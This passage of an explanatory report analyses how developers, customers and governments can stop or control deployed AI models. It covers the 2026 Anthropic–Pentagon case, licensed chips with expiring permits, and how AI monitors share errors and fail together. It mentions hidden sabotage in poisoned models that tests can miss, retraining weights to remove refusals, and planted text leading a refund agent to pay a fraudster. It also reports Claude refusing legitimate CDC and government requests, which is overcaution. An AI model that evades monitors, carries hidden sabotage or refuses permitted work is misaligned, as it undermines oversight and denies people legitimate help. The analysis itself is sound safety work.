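The table shows what a developer can usually still do in each setting. The row on closed networks describes Claude Gov, the version of Claude for US national security agencies. That row draws on the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

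| Where the model runs | What the developer can see | How it can update the model | How it can restrict use | Whether it can stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own servers | Everything it chooses to record | Whenever it likes | By blocking any request, user or kind of use | Yes |
| A cloud partner's servers | Whatever the two companies have agreed to share | With the partner's cooperation | With the same checks, if they run there too | Yes, with the partner's cooperation |
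| A customer's closed network | Neither the prompts nor how the customer uses the model | By offering a new model, which the customer tests and can decline | By training and by contract | No |
| Any computer, from downloaded weights | Nothing | By publishing a new version, which users can ignore | By training, until someone undoes it, and by licence terms | No |

Cloud hosting weakens control only a little if the developer and the cloud provider cooperate. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, for example, also applies to models hosted this way. But storing the weights in more places gives people more opportunities to steal them.

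The developer loses much more on a closed network. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Anthropic's usage policy is only a contract there, because the company can't see or prevent breaches.

Training is the only technical restriction that stays with the weights wherever they are run. A model that has learned to refuse certain requests will refuse them on any network, even if it should accept some of them. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Users who download a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing, which takes far less computing than building a new model.

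### The Pentagon's fear of a remote switch

In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court over how much control a developer keeps over a model on a closed network. The Pentagon had asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on February 27 to accept. He said that otherwise he would label the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the label would imply that Claude endangers national security and using the Act would imply that Claude is essential to it. Anthropic refused and was labeled a supply chain risk.

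The Pentagon argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour before or during a military operation if the company felt someone was crossing its "red lines" (Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*). Under Secretary Emil Michael gave two reasons. He said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. He also said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. Commanders have reason to worry if they need a supplier's approval during an operation, even if the supplier always gives it.

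Anthropic called the first episode a misunderstanding. Before the designation, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that he did not object to that use. The company relied mainly on a technical defence, telling an appeals court in April that it could not manipulate Claude on classified military networks (AP's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon’s claims about its control over AI technology*). It also told the California district court that it could not access, alter or shut down a model there, and that a deployed model does not change by itself. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a whole new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it for use.

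The government offered no evidence against this account and changed its own argument. On March 17, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, the government was arguing that Anthropic might supply a poisoned model, one with hidden sabotage.

Tests can easily miss that kind of sabotage. If a hidden instruction takes effect on one prompt in a million and the Pentagon tries 10,000 prompts, it has about a 1 percent chance of finding the instruction.

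The Pentagon's fear of a poisoned model is reasonable, but it applies to every AI supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque, so its only remaining objection specific to Claude was that it distrusted Anthropic.

### What the courts decided

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and two courts reached opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the California district court set aside the designation under the older law, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system. She found no basis for suspecting Anthropic of covert sabotage and concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

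The other designation rested on a 2018 law with a broader definition. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one, in a ruling quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority held that the law covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. It answered the point about a kill switch by noting that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in every new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Claude's built-in restrictions had also stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked.

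Neither ruling depends on the developer being able to switch off a deployed model. The appeals court was concerned that the Pentagon, though able to keep running its current model for as long as it likes, will gradually fall behind without new ones. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

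This is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a weaker one for calling a company a security risk, because every developer decides in training what its model will refuse. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On November 20, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s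 Case Next?* (2026)). Until a court rules otherwise, the label bars the military and its contractors from using Claude.

So far, the government has interrupted its own use of Claude far more than Anthropic has. Several agencies cut off access within days of President Trump's February 27 announcement, and the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### Why the reassurance costs control

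Anthropic's best argument in court was that it had almost no control over Claude on the Pentagon's networks. That lack of control protects the Pentagon from interruption, but it would also prevent Anthropic from stopping a dangerous failure.

Suppose Anthropic discovers that Claude Gov misreads map coordinates in a certain format. On its own servers, the company could block such requests within minutes and search its records for past mistakes. On a closed network, it could only warn the Pentagon and offer a new model, which Anthropic would have to train and the Pentagon would have to test. If the fault appears only in military work, Anthropic may never learn of it, because it can't see the prompts.

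The Pentagon runs Claude and can still withdraw it, as several agencies did in February. If the worry is a malfunction, this may be the best arrangement, because the military knows what it is using Claude for and would suffer from the mistakes. It works much less well if the worry is the customer's own conduct. A contract that forbids mass surveillance doesn't help much if only the customer can detect its own breaches.

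The Pentagon therefore had to trust Anthropic about what was in the next model, and Anthropic had to trust the Pentagon about how it was using the current one, because neither could check.

A developer could supply a monitor that can block requests, for the customer to run. This would restore quick intervention on a closed network without giving the developer a remote switch. But the customer could turn the monitor off, so it would protect against accidents and dishonest employees more than against a decision by the customer's leadership.

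### Chips that need a renewable licence

Another way to keep some control without a live connection is to make permission expire. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed this for the chips in AI data centres. Each chip would contain a security module that stops the chip from working without an up-to-date licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. The main purpose was to enforce export controls, since a smuggled chip would stop working when its licence ran out.

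Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a simple version in detail:

1. The chip's owner applies to a regulator, which issues a small file that identifies the chip, gives the licence a number and states how many clock cycles the chip may run. The regulator signs the file with a secret key.
2. The chip checks that the signature is genuine, that the file names this chip, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
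3. The chip records the number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the permitted cycles to a meter. The meter counts down as the chip runs.
4. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

The regulator stops the chip by not issuing the next licence. In Petrie's example, a licence allows 10^15 cycles, which last about six to eight days at 1.5 to 2 billion cycles per second.

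The chip has to stop by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, offline and shielded from radio signals. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, compares this to a dead man's switch, which stops a machine when its operator lets go.

### How long a licence should last

A chip can't tell whether the regulator has refused a licence or the connection has failed. It therefore keeps running for the same length of time in both cases. If the regulator tops up the chip's allowance to L days of continuous use every k days, then

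time until a refused chip stops = length of outage it can survive = between L − k and L days

With a seven-day allowance renewed daily, a chip that is refused renewal runs for another six to seven days, and the licensing service can be down for up to six days without stopping any chips. With a one-hour allowance renewed every ten minutes, a refused chip stops after 50 to 60 minutes, but an hour-long outage would stop every chip that relies on the service, including those running hospital software.

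OpenAI's agents took about 44 hours to download Hugging Face's private source code. If someone had detected the break-in at once and stopped renewing the licences, hourly licences would have expired in time to stop it, but weekly ones would not. Petrie nevertheless favours licences lasting days, with backup ways to deliver them, such as satellite links or a storage device carried to the data centre. This makes sense for smuggled chips, which an owner might use for years, but it is far too slow for stopping an agent that is already attacking someone.

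In Petrie's 2025 design, even a chip with a long licence would stop immediately after a short power cut during a licensing outage, because its allowance returns to zero whenever it loses power. Losing every copy of the regulator's secret key would disable the chips permanently, so Petrie suggests keeping backups. A thief with the key could issue unlimited licences, so Petrie also suggests requiring several parties to sign each one.

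A lapsed licence also stops everything the chip is doing. The module counts cycles whatever they are used for, so it can't distinguish malicious customers from honest ones. A developer that hosts its own model has much better options. Licensed chips would be most useful when a model's weights have been stolen or downloaded, because the developer then has no other way to control it.

The Pentagon would presumably object to any licence that someone else could refuse to renew, because the chip could then stop working during an operation. The Pentagon could hold the key itself, but then it would again be the only party able to shut the chip off.

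### How far licensed chips have come

CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the necessary hardware secure enough. Petrie thought a weaker version could reach existing chips through a software update within a year, and that Nvidia's H100 already seemed to have the right security features. Both estimates assumed that companies would do the work. As of late 2026, the published work still consists mainly of designs and lists of unsolved problems, and no government appears to require operating licences for AI chips.

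The hardest problem is that an attacker may own the chip and can open it up. Petrie's 2025 design spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each controlling some operation the chip needs. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the parts next to them. Ten thousand such circuits would take up only about 0.5 percent of an H100. The burden on the licensing service would be larger. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand circuits each and two licences per circuit per day, which comes to two billion licences a day.

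*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists four open problems: tampering, the owners' privacy, cost and the time needed for large-scale development. Politicians have shown more interest in finding chips than in switching them off. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have security features, which might include periodic location checks (CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*). A location check could reveal a smuggled chip but would not stop it from running.

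### What open weights mean for control through hosting

Without such chips, hosting is the main source of control over frontier models, and it works only for the short time before people can get the same abilities elsewhere. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The research group Epoch AI found a longer gap in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

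A developer that blocks a dangerous use of its newest model may therefore delay that use by only a few months. The delay can still be useful if defenders fix software before attackers have equally good tools. The 18 days without Fable 5 were about a fifth of a three-month lead, and they helped only to the extent that someone used them to reduce the danger.

A check prevents less harm once attackers can get much the same help from a downloadable model, so the developer should then consider loosening it. The strictest checks belong on abilities that only closed models have. Developers would have to test abilities one by one to find these, because downloadable models that are three months behind on average could already have some abilities and be a year away from others.

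Cloud companies keep some control over a model after its weights are public. The largest models need expensive chips, which many people rent from a cloud company that can suspend their accounts. Attackers can avoid this control if they own enough hardware or can manage with a smaller model.

Downloaded weights are an honest customer's best protection against interruption. If the furniture retailer ran its refund agent on its own copy of a model, an order to the developer like the one in June would not affect the agent. But the retailer would have to run its own checks, watch for fraud at night and find out for itself when the model had a serious fault. Even if the developer published a corrected version, the retailer might never install it.

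## One controller as a single point of failure

A retailer that runs its own model relies entirely on its own checks and staff, so these can become a single point of failure. A single point of failure is one component, company or authority whose error or absence disables the whole system. Concentrating control in one place can go wrong in four ways.

| Danger | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
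| The mechanism breaks | A faulty file for a bot detector took down much of Cloudflare's network | A backup that works differently |
| Someone hijacks the mechanism | A stranger copied an owner's display name and got an agent to shut itself down | Better identity checks, or a second approval |
| The holder misuses it | The Pentagon feared that Anthropic would disable Claude during an operation | A second approval, or a court |
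| The holder fails to act | OpenAI's staff let an evaluation continue after the June 27 alert | Another person who can order a stop |

Some of these remedies conflict. If two managers have to approve every stop, a rogue manager can't take the service offline alone, but a dangerous service could keep running because one manager is asleep. If either manager can order a stop, one can act while the other is asleep, but a rogue manager can also take the service offline alone.

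A broken mechanism can also either trigger needlessly or fail to trigger when needed. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018), a guide to emergency shutdown systems in industrial plants, points out that a needless stop is obvious at once, while a jammed valve goes unnoticed until it needs to close. Similarly, Anthropic's biology classifier was off for about eleven months in its contractor system. A developer therefore has to keep sending its own harmful test requests to find out whether its checks still work.

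### Failing open and failing closed

When a check breaks, the software around it either fails open and lets every request through, or fails closed and blocks them all. Industrial shutdown circuits typically fail closed. The plant runs only while current flows through the circuit, so a broken wire shuts the plant down.

When harm is rare, failing closed blocks far more legitimate requests than harmful ones. In the earlier example of a service with 100 million requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful, an hour of failing closed would block about 4.2 million legitimate requests and 42 harmful ones. That is worthwhile only if a harmful request does at least about 100,000 times as much damage as blocking a legitimate one. Help with a biological weapon might do that much damage, but help with a fraudulent refund would not.

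But an attacker may deliberately overload a check that fails open, then send as many harmful requests as the service will accept. With a million harmful requests in that hour, failing closed would block only about four legitimate requests for each harmful one. However, if the check fails closed, a vandal can overload it to take the service down.

The operator can choose differently for different actions. If the furniture retailer's fraud check breaks, its agent could hold all refunds until Monday and still answer questions about deliveries.

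### Two protective systems that caused outages

CrowdStrike sells security software that monitors computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can block malicious programs but can also crash the whole computer.

At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out new detection rules that used 21 pieces of information. The software on customers' computers supplied only 20. When it looked for the 21st, it read past the end of the list and Windows crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), earlier rules had accepted any value for the 21st item, so the mismatch had never caused trouble. The program that validated new rules was also written to expect 21 items, so it didn't catch the mismatch.

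CrowdStrike withdrew the rules after 78 minutes. By then they had affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Many of the affected companies run critical services, and TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports major disruption at hospitals and airlines.

Recovery took much longer than withdrawing the rules, because the computers kept crashing as they restarted and at first people had to repair them by hand. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), over 97 percent of its Windows software was back online on July 24 and about 99 percent on July 29, ten days after the crash.

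CrowdStrike released its main software in stages, starting with its own staff, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that these precautions did not cover detection rules. The company has since added staged releases for the rules and given customers more control over when they receive them.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for websites and protects them from attack, had a similar failure on November 18, 2025. One of its classifiers estimates whether each request comes from a person or a bot, using features listed in a file. A change to database permissions put duplicate entries into that file, doubling its size. The software normally used about 60 features and could handle at most 200. The file now listed more than that, so the software crashed and visitors saw error pages.

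Cloudflare (2025) dates the first failures to 11:20 UTC. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were back to normal by 17:06. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019. The outage also affected OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet outages.

Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack. The system produced a new file every five minutes, and at first only some of the database servers had the change, so the network kept recovering and failing. By coincidence, Cloudflare's separately hosted status page went down too.

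Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledges that the company's own security systems then kept staff from the tools they needed, which slowed the repair. Many customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page relied on another Cloudflare service that had failed. An AI developer would have a similar problem if its engineers used a model to investigate alarms and then had to switch that model off.

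Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic software at the time. The newer one returned errors, so it failed closed. The older one kept working but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers with rules to block bots would have blocked many real visitors. Software that fails open can still cause needless blocking if another program treats a missing score as a bad one.

Cloudflare finished a repair programme in May 2026. If its software can't read a new configuration, it now keeps using the last one that worked, which the company calls failing "stale". If no old configuration is available, the bot classifier fails open. Staff also have backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 of them practised using it in April.

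Both companies had sent updates everywhere at once because attackers change their methods quickly. An AI developer has the same reason to hurry when it updates a classifier to block a new jailbreak. If it first tried the update on 1 percent of traffic for 20 minutes, a faulty update would interrupt 1 percent of users instead of all of them, but the model would stay exposed to the jailbreak for 20 more minutes. The delay is usually worth it, though perhaps not if someone is using the jailbreak in a serious attack at that moment.

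### Voting between independent controllers

Industrial plants often use a vote among several sensors to determine whether to shut down. Feldgoise and colleagues mention these shutdown systems as an established counterpart to AI kill switches. Suppose each controller has a 1 percent chance of failing to stop a harmful action and a 2 percent chance of stopping a harmless one, and that the controllers' errors are independent.

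| Who must vote to stop | Chance of failing to stop when needed | Chance of a needless stop |
|---|---|---|
| The only controller | 1% | 2% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 3.96% |
| Both of two | 1.99% | 0.04% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.12% |

With two controllers, the operator can greatly reduce one risk but roughly doubles the other. Three controllers reduce both. A two-of-three system fails to stop only if at least two controllers miss the same harmful action, which has a probability of

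3 × p² × (1 − p) + p³

where p is the chance that one controller misses it. The same formula with p = 2% gives the chance of a needless stop.

Kenexis recommends a single device wherever it is good enough, because three devices cost more and are harder to maintain. Extra AI monitors could also be expensive. Three monitoring systems like OpenAI's would each use about 20 percent as much inference compute as the work they monitor, or about 60 percent in total. Two-stage checking would use less compute, but the later monitors couldn't catch what the first one misses.

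### Shared causes of failure

The voting table is too optimistic if one fault can disable several controllers. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviews about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and estimates that shared causes account for 11 to 20 percent of dangerous hidden failures, depending on the equipment. An industry handbook had assumed 5 to 7 percent. The figures varied a lot between installations, and some installations had no shared failures for certain kinds of equipment.

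Suppose 15 percent of each controller's mistakes have a cause that affects all three. The chance that a two-of-three system fails to stop is then about

0.15% + 0.02% = 0.17%

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that at least two controllers fail separately. The chance of a needless stop rises to about 0.39 percent. Voting still makes a failure to stop about 6 times less likely than with one controller, compared with 34 times if all mistakes are independent.

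A shared cloud provider can do even more damage. If all three monitors run on a cloud that is down 0.5 percent of the time, and they fail open, the chance of missing a harmful action rises from 0.03 to about 0.53 percent. If they fail closed, the outages cause needless stops instead. A thief who breaks into the company's login system may also be able to hijack all three controllers at once and cast their votes.

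AI monitors also tend to make the same mistakes as one another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often pairs of open models accept the same false statement. If two monitors miss harmful cases at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, then

chance that both miss = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁)) × √(p₂ × (1 − p₂))

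If two monitors each missed 1 percent of cases and their mistakes were independent, both would miss the same case 0.01 percent of the time. With a correlation of ρ = 0.26 between their mistakes, that would rise to about 0.27 percent.

Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.26 for one kind of activation classifier on models from different families, compared with 0.36 for models from the same family. Mixing families barely reduced the shared mistakes, from 9.8 to 8.9 percent of false statements, and with another kind of classifier the rate was slightly higher across families. But those classifiers made many more mistakes than a good safety monitor should. When mistakes are rare, nearly all the shared ones come from correlation rather than chance, so the same drop from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce them by about a quarter. This assumes that monitors with a 1 percent miss rate have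 similar correlations, which the experiment didn't test.

Adding more monitors soon stops helping. If n monitors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language models acting as judges, which makes the nine worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth less than 2.6. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 came to about 2.6 as well.

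Better models may not solve this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

People working independently also tend to make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts a classic experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and also found many shared failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites recent studies in which diversity helped but did not come close to making failures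 independent. An AI monitor will probably share fewer mistakes with a fixed spending limit or a person who phones the customer than with another AI monitor.

### How safeguards can weaken together

Even very different safeguards can weaken together if the same managers set the rules for all of them. Carlucci and colleagues looked for this problem in their generic frontier developer, whose engineers use a coding agent. Besides STPA, they used two other systems-safety methods. STECA checks a plan of operations for missing controllers and feedback. FRAM examines how ordinary variation in people's work can combine to cause trouble even when nothing has broken.

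Frontier developers don't publish a plan of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues assembled one from safety frameworks, risk reports and laws. Four responsibilities in it have no named holder: maintaining the rules on what a model may access, assessing catastrophic risk, reporting incidents, and pausing or restricting a model. The companies may have assigned all four internally, but outsiders can't tell who would order a pause or who would do so in that person's absence.

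The FRAM analysis found a shared cause in the policy group that sets the agent's permissions, code review requirements and alarm thresholds. Under pressure to get more done, the group may allow exceptions to the permissions, delete alarm rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same number of reviewers while the agent writes more code. Each decision can be sensible, but together they weaken every safeguard. If three independent safeguards each miss 10 percent of problems, 0.1 percent get past all three. If each starts missing 20 percent, 0.8 percent get past all three, eight times as many.

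Carlucci and colleagues describe three other ways safeguards could weaken. A new model can arrive overnight while the monitors are still adjusted to the old one. The agent's own code and tests can gradually become the standard for judging its later work. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation before its code may check only whether the code matches the explanation.

These remain possibilities, because FRAM is meant for observing real work. To find out whether safeguards are weakening in practice, the paper proposes giving an auditor confidential figures, such as how long people take to respond to alerts and how many permission exceptions have accumulated. The public would get only summaries, so that attackers couldn't learn where the gaps are.

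### Dividing authority

The voting arithmetic also applies to people. These rough estimates show how much delay each way of dividing authority adds.

| Arrangement | Added delay before a stop | Added delay before a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Two people must approve | Minutes, or hours at night | About the same |
| One person can pause, and someone else must approve the restart | None | Minutes to days |
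| A court can review the order afterwards | None | Days to months |
| Outside auditors check the controls | None | Weeks, if the restart needs their approval |

Two-person approval protects against a rogue or mistaken manager, but it requires both people to respond. If each person independently responds within ten minutes 90 percent of the time, two named people will both respond in time 81 percent of the time, and at least two of three will 97 percent of the time. A company that wants two approvals should therefore have at least three people on call, preferably in different time zones, because all three of OpenAI's alerts before it discovered the Hugging Face break-in came at a weekend.

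Separating the power to pause from the power to restart avoids most of the delay. Suppose any one of three people can pause a model for 30 minutes, but keeping it off longer requires two of them to agree. With the error rates in the voting table, the chance that all three fail to pause a harmful action is one in a million. They would needlessly pause the model in about 6 percent of the harmless cases they examine and keep it off longer in 0.12 percent of all harmless cases. The remaining weakness is a 0.03 percent chance that the model comes back while it is still dangerous.

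These figures again depend on mistakes being independent. Three employees who report to the same executive may all hesitate to stop a profitable product, so at least one of them should have a job that doesn't depend on the product's sales.

Courts protect mainly against misuse. They are more independent than anyone inside the company or the agency that gave the order, but they are slow. The customer that sued over the suspension of Fable 5 had no ruling when the government withdrew its order a week later. In the Pentagon dispute, the California court set aside one of Anthropic's two labels six months after the secretary's deadline. Courts can discourage bad orders and undo long-lasting ones, but they can't do much about a stop that lasts a few days.

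Auditors are also too slow for emergencies. Under California's SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. An agent that acts every ten seconds can take 8,640 actions in a day. Auditors are more useful beforehand, when they can check that the on-call list is up to date, that the stop works on every route, and that nobody has quietly made the alarms less sensitive.

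### What customers can do

A customer can't prevent a developer or a government from stopping a model, but it can limit its losses. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) argues that companies need a plan for such a shutdown, now that members of Congress have introduced several bills on stopping dangerous AI.

Gartner's *First Take*, a note from a consultancy that sells such advice, warns companies not to write software that works with only one supplier's model. It recommends sending requests through a separate program that can redirect them to another supplier or to an open model on the company's own servers.

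If each supplier is unavailable 1 percent of the time, a retailer with one supplier loses about three and a half days of service a year. With two independent suppliers, it loses less than an hour. If 15 percent of each supplier's downtime has a shared cause, it loses about 14 hours. The Cloudflare outage, for example, affected OpenAI and Anthropic at the same time. A hosted model and an open model on the retailer's own servers would share fewer causes of failure than two hosted models.

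Automatic switching can also undo a security stop. Suppose the developer suspends the retailer's refund agent because planted text has led it to pay a fraudster. If the retailer's software treats this as an ordinary outage, it will send the same text to the second supplier's model, which may keep paying. The software should switch automatically only for technical faults and wait for a person to decide after a security stop. The retailer should also keep the $200 refund limit in its payment software, where it applies whichever model is running.

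Employees can also take over some of the work, but they would need access to the orders, written instructions and enough practice. They couldn't handle as many customers as the agent, so the retailer should decide in advance what can wait. Refunds for a dangerous bunk bed should probably come before questions about fabric.

An untested plan may fail when the company needs it. The retailer could switch off its main model for an hour every few months to see whether the backup works. It also needs a plan for returning to normal, because a hurried workaround can leave security weaker long after an outage ends. After the Cloudflare outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected companies, including who had approved emergency changes, whether staff had moved work to unapproved services, and whether anyone planned to undo these workarounds.

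The right amount to spend depends on what an outage would cost. If losing the agent costs the retailer $4,000 a day, an 18-day suspension like the one in June would cost $72,000. A second supplier that prevents the whole loss and costs $20,000 a year to connect, test and secure is worthwhile if the chance of such a suspension is above 28 percent a year. A manual plan that prevents half the loss and costs $3,000 a year is worthwhile if the chance is above about 8 percent. A small retailer might reasonably choose only the manual plan, while a hospital that relies on a model for urgent work would probably need both.
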